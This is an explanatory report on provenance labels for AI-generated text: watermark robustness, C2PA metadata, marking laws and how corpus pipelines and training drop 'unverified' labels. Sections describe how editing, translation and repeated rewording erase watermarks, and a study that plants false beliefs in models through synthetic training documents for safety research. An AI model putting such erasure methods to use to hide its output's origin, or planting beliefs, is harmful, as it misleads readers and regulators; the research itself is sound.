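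Editing can affect whether a watermark is detected. 樊 (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for lightly edited text in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a *China Science Daily* article that includes an interview with textGrain's first author. *SAMark* (2026) proposes a paragraph-based watermark and compares it with older schemes on paraphrased text. The older schemes include the green list and EXP, which, like SynthID-Text, leaves a model's probabilities unchanged on average.

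| Scheme | Tested by | Detected unedited | Detected after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 400 tokens | OpenAI | 92% | 66% with a tenth of the words swapped for synonyms, 17% with a quarter |
| Green list | *SAMark* | 100% | 77.7% and 29.0% after two kinds of document paraphrase |
| EXP | *SAMark* | 99.4% | 24.6% and 11.5% after the same two |

All of these allow 1% false positives. The two *SAMark* rows suggest that schemes that perform equally well on unedited text can differ widely after a single paraphrase, so detection rates on unedited text are a poor guide to how a mark will perform after several handoffs. *SAMark* reports the best results for its own method in most conditions, but this is again a comparison by the method's developers.

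False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as detection falls. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages carry a mark. At 95% detection and 1% false positives, the detector flags 95 marked passages and 9 unmarked ones, so about 9% of the flags are wrong. If editing lowers detection to 17%, it flags 17 marked passages and the same 9 unmarked ones, so about 35% of the flags are wrong.

The watermark held up better in a calculation in the 2023 paper, which assumed a strict version of the scheme that never uses a red token and a text two and a half times as long as OpenAI's. That text, of 1,000 tokens, still scored 6.3 after a hostile editor with full knowledge of the lists had altered 200 tokens. Length helps because paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original wording. With enough text, a weakened watermark can become detectable again, so it is more likely to be found in a reworded 40-page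 report than in a reworded paragraph.

Translation damages a watermark more than most edits do, because it replaces every word. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats translation and paraphrase as strong tests of a watermarking scheme, and both OpenAI and Anthropic list translation among the ways their marks get lost. Translation can also add a mark. If Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the result carries Claude's mark even when a person wrote the original. The watermark therefore labels the origin of the wording, which can differ from the origin of the claim. A Spanish cardiologist's paper that Claude translated into English would be marked as machine-made, but if someone retold a chatbot's guess in their own words, the retelling would have no mark.

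Proofreading usually leaves a mark too faint to detect. Anthropic notes that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. The Chinese article says that text polished by an OpenAI model carries the textGrain mark even if the model changed only a sentence or two. Both can be true, since a mark may be present but too weak to detect.

### What the impossibility results prove

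*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) often comes up in arguments about whether watermarking can work at all. It proves that, under certain assumptions, no "strong" watermark exists, meaning one that nobody can erase without noticeably damaging the text. The proof assumes that an attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, that the attacker can make small changes that often keep it good, and that enough such changes could lead from any good answer to practically any other. Under those assumptions, an attacker can erase the watermark of any present or future scheme without the key or any knowledge of how the scheme works.

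Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose, and they get easier to meet as freely available models improve. They are least plausible when a question has only one good answer, but such an answer has little room for a watermark anyway. The theorem doesn't show how much effort it takes to erase a watermark, and it doesn't apply to people who aren't trying to erase one.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, put a ceiling on any detector. Let TV be the total variation distance between machine text and human text, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one is then at most

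1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible detector can pick out the machine text from a human-machine pair at most 68% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. The argument's weak point is its assumption that TV is small. A watermark is designed to make TV large for whoever holds the key, and TV grows with the length of the text, so the limit matters mainly for short passages and for text that an unmarked model has rewritten.

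Someone who wants to remove a text watermark can therefore probably do so, and regulators shouldn't rely on watermarks when people are determined to deceive them. But the consultant who turned "drug A may reduce B" into a slide bullet wasn't hiding anything. In cases like this, the watermark disappears because the bullet is too short to carry it, and making watermarks more secure wouldn't help.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

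A watermark can also pass into a new model trained on marked text. The text repeatedly favours certain tokens after certain words, and the model learns some of these slight preferences. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They fine-tuned models on instructions and answers written by a watermarked model, then used the watermark's key to test whether the new models favoured the same tokens. With access to a new model's weights, they could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was marked. The strength of the trace depended on the watermark, the share of marked text and the training process.

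The owner of a text can use the effect deliberately. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner has a model rephrase a document several times, each time with a green-list watermark under a different key, then publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If a suspect model consistently assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, the model was very likely trained on the published version.

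The trace, though, labels only the model as a whole. It may show that some of the training text came from a particular provider's model, but not which of the new model's beliefs came from that text. A fine-tuned model that has learned "drug A reduces B" from a chatbot's output will repeat the claim with no indication of its source.

The trace may also cause false attributions. A model that has learned another company's watermark can reproduce some of it in its own output, and a detector with the original key could then attribute that text to the wrong model. A stronger trace makes it easier to identify what a model was trained on, but it also increases this risk.

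### Who can read the mark

A label is of little use at a handoff if the recipient can't read it, and an ordinary employee who suspects that a briefing was machine-written can't use either Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector. According to Anthropic's support page, Claude's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some business customers with their own marking duties. OpenAI grants access case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations, and its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark.

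The companies have reasons for this. OpenAI cited the risk of missed marks and false positives, and a student could lose a degree over a false positive. textGrain's first author said that with an open detector, people could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the mark no longer showed.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined how much an outsider can find out about a watermark without a key. The test asked Claude to write a string of digits and then pick one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, the digits just before the choice should push the choice in a consistent direction. Ten early versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on an open model revealed one likely kind of blind spot. If the software treats the digits in the prompt as text it has already seen, it leaves the watermark off where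 the test looks for it.

A redesigned test showed an effect more clearly. The probability of the favoured fruit varied by 0.57 across digit strings on Fable, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digit strings than for others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, and the official verdict was "inconclusive". The probability also varied by 0.59 on an open model without a watermark under similar conditions. After Anthropic marked the two other Claude models, one of them developed a shift about as large as Fable's, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Even with thousands of queries, this careful audit couldn't settle whether a model has a watermark, let alone whether a given paragraph does.

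Each company also has its own key, and one company's detector can't recognise another's mark. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to ask every provider. With five independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, almost 5% of unmarked texts would set off at least one.

### Content Credentials

Signed metadata can hold far more than a watermark. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use, a program that creates a file writes a manifest, a list of statements such as which tool made the file, when, and what happened to it afterwards. The program adds a hash, a short string of digits that changes if even one bit of the content changes. The maker then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash to confirm who signed the file and that the content hasn't changed since. A later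 editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest that refers back to the old one.

The hash check catches tampering but not removal of the manifest. If someone changes the picture and leaves the old manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. If software drops the manifest, the file looks like one that never had one. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways this happens.

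For such cases the standard provides a second link, called a soft binding. The maker either puts an invisible watermark with an identifier into the image or computes a fingerprint from what the image looks like. The maker also stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where someone who finds a stripped copy of the image can look it up using the watermark or fingerprint. This combines three of the carriers from the opening section, since a signal in the content leads to an outside register that holds the attached record. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID's image watermark to ChatGPT's images alongside C2PA metadata. OpenAI describes the two as complementary because the metadata holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

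Text has no comparable backup once someone copies it out of its file. The watermark in Claude's text carries no identifier linking it to a record. If there is enough text to detect the watermark, it can show that Claude was probably involved, but not the date, the prompt or the sources. A reader can't find those unless the provider is willing to search its own logs.

### What platforms keep

Even for images and video, where signed metadata works best, whether viewers see a label depends largely on the platforms that carry the files. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description, where few people look. That test used a single video, but the publication Indicator ran a larger audit the same autumn. It posted 516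 AI-made images and videos across several major platforms and found that the platforms labelled about 30% of them.

A label may be missing in these audits because the platform stripped the metadata on upload, or because it kept the metadata but didn't display it. In the second case, a determined reader could still recover the label, and the platform would only need to change what appears on the screen rather than how it processes files. Both tests predate the EU's marking duties, so platforms may do better now. Both also used images and video, not plain text, which has no metadata for a platform to keep when it appears in a social media post.

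### Marking laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act deals with machine origin mainly in Article 50. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output, including text, so that others can detect it as artificial. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period, which the Commission had at first proposed to run until February 2027. It has just ended, on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

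The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A code of practice fills in the details, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with the major providers. The threshold matters a good deal for single claims because a quoted sentence is about an eighth of that length.

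A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed the available techniques for effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability, and called them "promising". On the evidence above, that seems fair for effectiveness on long, unedited texts but generous otherwise, especially for interoperability, since there is no common detector.

Article 50 has a separate rule for organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must visibly disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

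China's rules are older and go further. Since 1 September 2025, providers there have had to add visible and hidden labels. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata and includes the type of content, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check for the metadata and display a notice when they find it, which addresses the failure in the two audits. Unlike a watermark, a metadata label survives any amount of rewording as long as the text stays in its file.

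California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed disclosures of origin in images, video and audio, as the policy institute CEPA points out. The Act does not cover text. The legislature delayed its start from January to August 2026. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users any provenance data they find, and they may not knowingly strip it.

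### A marked claim can be right and an unmarked one wrong

These marks are provenance labels, so they don't record whether anyone has checked a claim. The same watermark pattern appears in Claude's correct summary of a trial and in a paragraph where Claude made up the dose. A valid C2PA signature confirms who signed a file and that its content is unchanged, even if the file contains a false table. OpenAI's own guidance lists accuracy among the things a watermark can't establish. The mark would appear on the Spanish cardiologist's findings even if they had passed peer review, but not on the retold guess.

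The EU AI Act's exception for reviewed text lets a newspaper publish a machine-written article without a visible notice if an editor has reviewed it. The Act doesn't require the paper to tell readers that the review took place or what it covered. An unreviewed article that has lost its label therefore looks the same as a reviewed one that never needed one.

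## Data cards and what happens to labels when a training corpus is built

Programs now collect text from many web pages to build training corpora, the text that language models learn from. Building a corpus takes a series of handoffs in which software processes billions of pages, most of which nobody looks at.

Few developers publish their training corpora. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, does, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how it built Dolma 3, the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. Suppose a health site publishes an article containing the sentence "drug A may reduce B". A banner above it reads "Written with AI, not medically reviewed", and the page's code has fields for the author and the date. A few months later, a journal retracts the trial behind the claim, and the site adds a notice to the article.

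### From web page to training sequence

Ai2 took its web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the public web about once a month. Common Crawl stores each page's full code, so the banner, the author and the date are still there. The retraction notice is only in copies made after the site added it. Many pages have few labels to begin with. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found a publication date field in only 10 to 15% of the pages in each crawl.

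Next, a program called Resiliparse extracts the text. Corpus builders want the article without the menus and notices around it. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), for example, describes a Turkish corpus whose builders avoided Common Crawl's ready-made text because it still contained menus and boilerplate. Such a program can have difficulty distinguishing a disclosure banner from a cookie notice, so whether the banner survives depends largely on the page's layout. There seem to be no measurements of how often extractors remove these banners.

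The author and date fields are easier to trace because they sit in the page's code rather than its text. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another web corpus, reports that Resiliparse doesn't reliably recover publication dates, so the corpus's builders added a second extractor for them. The paper's comparison lists four well-known corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) as having no extracted page metadata.

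Simple rules then throw out spam, very short pages and pages full of symbols. Most of these rules discard the claim along with its label, so they don't leave the claim unlabelled. Rules that work line by line can remove the label and keep the claim. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), C4, an older corpus, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark. That rule would remove "Written with AI, not medically reviewed" because it has no full stop, but would keep the sentence about drug A.

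Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, probably affects labels more than any other step. When near-identical articles differ only in their headers or footers, Ai2 keeps the most recently crawled one. This can preserve a retraction notice, because the version with the notice replaces the earlier version without it. But if another site copied the article without the notice, and Common Crawl visited that site later, Ai2 keeps the unlabelled copy.

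Ai2 also looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, and removes the repeats while keeping at least one copy somewhere in the corpus. It removes short pieces of text between two longer repeated passages too. A site that puts the same long disclaimer on 10,000 articles could therefore lose nearly every copy of the disclaimer, so this step is more likely to strip labels from sites that use them consistently.

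A classifier then gives each page a quality score. Ai2 trained it on examples of good text from four collections, three of which consist of conversations with chatbots or machine-written answers, so it may well favour chatbot prose. The score measures how closely a page resembles those examples, not whether anyone has checked it. Ai2 then sampled higher-scoring pages more heavily, so a fluent, unchecked article can appear in the training data several times, which in a sense raises its status.

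Each page still has a record at this point. Records in *tdf olmo3 common crawl*, a third-party sample of Dolma 3 pages, can include a web address, dates, a topic and some processing data. One page filed under "health" is titled "Can Eutroxsig Thyroxine Cause Skin Allergy" and consists of garbled pharmacy spam. Its record has an address, a date and a licence, but nothing on whether the medical content is sound. The sample comes from the pool of pages before final selection, so this page may never have reached a model. Oumi, a developer of training software, publishes an even shorter field list for an earlier version of Dolma: an identifier, the text, two timestamps and a source.

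Finally, software turns the text into tokens and cuts it into sequences of at most 8,192. The model is trained only on these sequences, so it never receives a web address or date stored beside the text. Cutting can also separate a label in the text from its claim. This should be uncommon for web pages, which average about 840 tokens in Ai2's pool, but the academic PDFs average about 9,600, which is too long for one sequence. A retraction stamp on a paper's first page may be in one sequence and the paper's conclusions in the next. Training then removes the last link to the page, because a model's parameters don't point back to the documents they came from, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*.

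Wikipedia's editors mark doubtful statements with "citation needed", one of the few widely used validation labels that attach to a single claim. Ai2 ran its March 2023 copy of Wikipedia through a tool that strips out markup. The tag is markup, so the tool most likely removed it and left the doubtful statement in.

A corpus builder could prevent most of these losses:

| Step | Web documents left in Dolma 3 | How a builder could keep the label |
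|---|---|---|
| Crawling and extraction | 252.6 billion | Save banners, author lines and dates in fields beside the text |
| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion | Exempt common label phrases from line rules |
| Deduplication | 9.7 billion | Combine the labels of all copies in one record |
| Scoring and mixing | 3.15 billion | Store any evidence of checking separately from the quality score |
| Cutting into sequences | 3.15 billion | Repeat the label at the start of each piece |

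Only the last of these puts the label in the text the model trains on, and it is worth the extra tokens only if models learn to use such labels. The others would still help people who search, filter or audit the corpus.

### One card for ten billion documents

Corpus builders do document their work, but they describe the dataset as a whole. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about its contents, collection, intended uses and licence. A data card is a similar but usually shorter document. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, displays it on the dataset's page. A model card describes a model in the same way.

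The card for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* lists six sources with their sizes, names the language and licence, and links to the processing code. It doesn't mention machine-written text or fact-checking. Adding this information would help, but the card covers 9.97 billion documents and wouldn't show the status of each one. If it stated that 10% of them were machine-written, a reader still couldn't tell whether the article on drug A was among them. A card could name individual sources with a known status, such as a set of peer-reviewed papers, but even a peer-reviewed paper contains claims that no reviewer checked.

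Cards are also often missing or thin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked dataset documentation field by field on four repositories. Over 90% of the datasets had descriptions of their contents and the tasks people had used them for. None had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people described in it, and only a couple listed uses to avoid.

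The pattern also holds for models. Of 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 described the model's architecture, but fewer than 20 covered interpretability in detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable parts lists for Hugging Face models and found that the fields for training datasets and limitations were among the least often filled in. The design of the forms may partly explain this, since the 2025 dataset study suggests that people fill in what a repository's metadata structure prompts them for. If so, a site could raise documentation rates by adding a field.

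A good card also has to stay with the data when the data is copied. Whoever repackaged the sample of Dolma 3 pages above left the new dataset's card empty, so Ai2's documentation was lost in a single copy. The loss is worse for collections that combine hundreds of datasets. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that such collections often neglect or lose the original provenance because there is no standard structure for recording it.

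### What happens to licences

Researchers have traced licences through this system, but nobody has traced "unverified" labels. Licences are a reasonable stand-in because they are explicit, take a limited number of standard values and are supposed to affect everything made from the original. If a dataset bars commercial use and an application built on it carries a licence without that restriction, a program can count the loss, whereas counting lost hedges requires a judge to decide how sure a sentence sounds.

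The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers that includes Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and recorded it wrongly in more than 50%. Some of the wrong entries listed a more permissive licence than the dataset's creators had intended.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub. This gave 232,270 chains of two handoffs each. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence. Missing licences were often filled in later in the chain without anyone having obtained permission. Of the chains that started from an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence.

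For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, is labelled Apache-2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. In the study, 1,656 applications rely on the model. The label doesn't show that nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, or that three require anyone who builds on them to keep the same terms.

Where all three items had a licence, permissive ones such as Apache-2.0 survived both handoffs in 95.1% of cases, while every category that imposes real obligations survived in fewer than 7%. "Sharealike" licences, the kind on those three datasets, reached the application in 739 of the 15,678 chains that started with one, or 4.7%.

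The 95.1% may overstate how often developers passed the label on. Permissive licences are the usual choice for software, so a developer who never looked at the dataset would probably pick one anyway, and the study would count the label as having survived. Counts of status labels would have the same problem. If most documents carry a default "reviewed" stamp, the stamps will usually match from one document to the next whether or not anybody passed them on. The survival of unusual labels is better evidence that people pass labels on.

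Different licences also disappear at different steps. Licences written for machine learning, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, survived from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases but from model to application in only 4.2%. Copyleft licences, which require derived software to stay open, survived the first step in 0.9% of cases and the second in 39.0%. Jewitt and colleagues point out that copyleft originated in software, where tools have supported it for decades. If that explains the difference, a label survives best when people's tools already recognise it.

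*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, examines the licence text and copyright notices that even permissive licences require users to pass on. Of the applications, 74.2% had both for their own code, so developers evidently know how to label their own work. But when a model came with a complete notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept that notice.

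These studies cover only the better-documented part of the field, because just 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. Many of the chains also share the same datasets. The most widely used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model built on an unlicensed dataset was given a definite licence. A few missing labels at the source can therefore cause much of the problem, and adding them would help thousands of applications.

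The survival rate of licences is still a poor estimate of the rate for status labels. A licence covers a whole dataset and isn't affected by rewording a sentence, whereas "checked" applies to one claim as worded. It is also legally unsettled whether a model must inherit its dataset's licence, so some of the counted losses may be lawful choices. Dropping "unverified" from a claim that is still unverified has no such justification. People can sue over a lost licence but usually not over a lost status label, which is a reason to expect status labels to survive no better than licences.

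### How much of the web is machine-written

The best current estimate is that about 24% of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contain passages that AI wrote or edited. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by sampling 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

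For Pew, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages with a date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The two studies agree on where machine text is most common, but not on how common it is:

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 |
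|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both teams used the same main detector, Open Pangram, which looks for wording typical of AI. Pew reported the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, and it flags a share *q* of all pages, the true share is

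*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

On English text outside its training data, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written passages. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no text was machine-written. With these rates, a flagged share of 20% would mean a true share of about 23%. The team's actual model adds a second detector for English pages and uses separate error rates for different kinds of page.

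The studies also count different pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of pages. They put the share among English-only pages at 32.8%. If short pages never set off the detector and English pages pass the length test as often as others, the detector would flag about 14% of all English pages (0.328 × 0.58 × 0.725), before any false alarms. That is fairly close to Pew's 10%, and Pew's stricter threshold could explain the remaining difference. The higher figure is the better estimate of how much substantial text on the web involves AI.

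The estimate is less reliable outside English. The detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in other languages, and the 17.0% reported for pages without English depends heavily on that rate. If the detector actually catches half, the true share would be nearer 12%. On pages that mix English with another language, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of the old human-written ones. The correction accounts for this, but a flag on any individual mixed-language page is unreliable.

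A corpus can contain more or less machine text than the web it came from. Ai2's card for Dolma 3 doesn't include a figure for the corpus's share of machine text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of English-only pages involving AI rose by 10.8 points a year from January 2025 to reach 32.8% in August 2026, which implies about 16% at the end of 2024, when Dolma 3 stops. Most of the corpus's 104 Common Crawl snapshots predate ChatGPT, so its share before filtering was probably well below 16%. Filtering could have raised or lowered the share, since spam rules remove a lot of low-quality machine text and the quality classifier may favor better machine text.

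None of the major open corpora discussed here seems to mark which of its web pages are machine-written. Computing time should not be a major obstacle, since Open Pangram processed about 30 pages a second for Visokay and colleagues, and at that rate 1,000 machines could score Dolma 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated pages in under four days. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle, because if 10% of the pages were machine-written, about 36% of the flagged pages would be human-written. A builder would do better to store the detector's score and version than a plain "AI-generated" tag, so that later users could set their own threshold or run a better detector.

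## Whether a model learns the label together with the claim

Suppose a corpus builder keeps the label "Written with AI, not medically reviewed" at the top of the article on drug A. A model trained on the article may learn that an unreviewed article made the claim, or it may learn only the claim, and experiments have produced both results.

### What next-token training rewards

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely, which reduces the loss, the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training on "drug A reduces B" makes "reduces B" more likely after "drug A" even if the claim is false.

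A label lowers the loss only where it makes other text easier to predict. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about drug A. Fifty come from papers that open with a retraction notice and say that the drug works, and fifty come from other papers and say that it doesn't. A model that ignores the notices can do no better than give each version a probability of 50%, which costs one bit per sentence. A model that uses the notices can cut this cost to zero. Now suppose the corpus contains only the fifty retracted papers. They all say that the drug works, so the notice adds nothing to the prediction. In general, if X is the rest of the preceding text, the most that a label L can save in predicting the next piece of text Y is

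I(Y; L | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, L)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

For an obscure claim, the corpus with only retracted papers is probably the more realistic one, because few people write rebuttals of obscure claims. A model trained on it could learn to expect "drug A works" only after a retraction notice. But the corpus has no examples of what follows "drug A" without a notice, so a model that repeats the claim everywhere would have the same loss. Only experiments can show which of these two models training tends to produce.

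The label's position also matters, because a label can affect how a model predicts a claim only if it comes before the claim. The analyst's bracketed note came after the claim about drug A, so it could not affect the prediction of that claim.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) argue that ordinary pretraining gives models little chance to learn which sources to trust. The documents come in no particular order and without metadata, so a model has to recognise sources mainly by their style. It also rarely sees two documents on the same subject together, so it can notice a contradiction only by comparing a text with what it has already absorbed, which has no clear attribution either. They offer this to explain why models often relied on untrustworthy documents in a prompt in their tests, but they didn't train a model to check the explanation.

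### Labels that models did learn

A model can infer which source is reliable if the training text contains the evidence. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. The training text also included unsourced descriptions of 40 of the chatbots, each matching one of the two sources. The team then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots did.

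The model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining chatbots when the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 92% when they agreed 75% of the time, and 60% when they agreed 50% of the time, where neither source had the better record. No document stated that TechNews was reliable, so the model must have learned this from the pattern of agreement. The test only covered recalling a description, and early attempts to get the model to act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

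In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used meaningless labels. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random six-letter tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In a later round of training, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about them. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag.

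The effect was small but statistically clear, and it disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. The effect is a little odd, because treating the tags differently did not reduce the loss in the later round. The model had apparently carried over a way of learning from the earlier one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the parameters. When a definition had the reliable tag, its gradient was closer in direction to that of its matching answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. They don't consider this a complete explanation.

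Some of their other results matter for anyone who wants to put status labels into a corpus:

- When the tag was right for 95% of definitions, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a correct one with the unreliable tag. A mistaken "verified" can therefore outweigh contrary evidence in the training text.
- When the tag came after the definition, it had no effect on whether the model could name the person behind an alias, and only a weak effect on other questions.
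- In a separate run, the team replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming the person after "is", but on questions about the person's attributes, such as country, the two made no difference. Even plain negation, which the model had seen countless times in pretraining, did only part of its job.

A model can also learn a provenance label well enough to reproduce it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a small model on 100,000 documents of invented biographical facts, each with its own identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to cite identifiers and tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. When the identifier appeared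 only once, at the start or end of the document, the model mostly failed to cite documents from the test half.

Khalifa and colleagues think that a single identifier becomes tied to the document as a whole rather than to the individual facts in it. If they are right, a banner at the top of a web page is poorly placed, and so is a label that appears only once per training sequence. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It also worked fairly well to put the identifier only once, at the end, and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

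### Newer training with markers and metadata

The studies above used small or artificial datasets. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned confidence markers throughout their training. They were trained on an entirely synthetic corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens, based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The corpus pairs questions with answers and short reasoning traces, in which special symbols mark individual steps as certain or uncertain. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

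To test the markers, the team asked four of its models about Wikipedia subjects and checked each claim in the answers against the subject's article. It then compared answers whose traces had mostly "certain" symbols with those whose traces had mostly "uncertain" ones.

| Model size | Factual score, mostly "certain" | Factual score, mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
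| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The markers carry no information about accuracy in the smallest model and some in the three larger ones. Among those three, there is no clear trend with size, since the gap is widest at 350 million parameters. The three larger models also made about 15 to 20% fewer claims when their traces were mostly uncertain.

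These markers describe the model's confidence in its own answer, whereas a status label describes the claim in the source. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce a useful confidence signal from training text full of examples, but not that marking a claim "uncertain" in that text makes the model less confident in the claim. It's also unclear whether the markers are what makes the models more truthful. Removing the reasoning traces entirely from the training data lowered the 600-million-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 9.1 points, but the traces contain much besides the markers.

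Another approach is to put metadata, such as a web domain, in front of each training document. Ahdritz and Kleiman recommend this to teach models about sources, though they describe the models trained this way so far as small proofs of concept. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of "useful" documents and found that the model then answered questions about them better. "Useful" there depended on how many documents covered a subject, not on whether anyone had checked them. A domain name may help a model predict style, subject and perhaps reliability, but it also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the document.

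### Warnings that had little effect

The strongest evidence that models can learn a claim without its label comes from *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who wanted to plant false beliefs in models for safety research. In their main method, a language model writes 40,000 documents that treat a false claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then train another model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They count a model as believing the claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. For example, after training on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong temperature in related tasks.

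The 24 claims tested varied in plausibility. Some described invented recent events, and others contained technical errors that only an expert would notice. The "egregious" ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

To test whether apparent credibility mattered, the team attributed the documents' claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, to believable invented ones in another, and to nobody in particular in a third. The model believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Rewriting the documents in lay language weakened belief on some tests, although this changed much more of the text than swapping names did.

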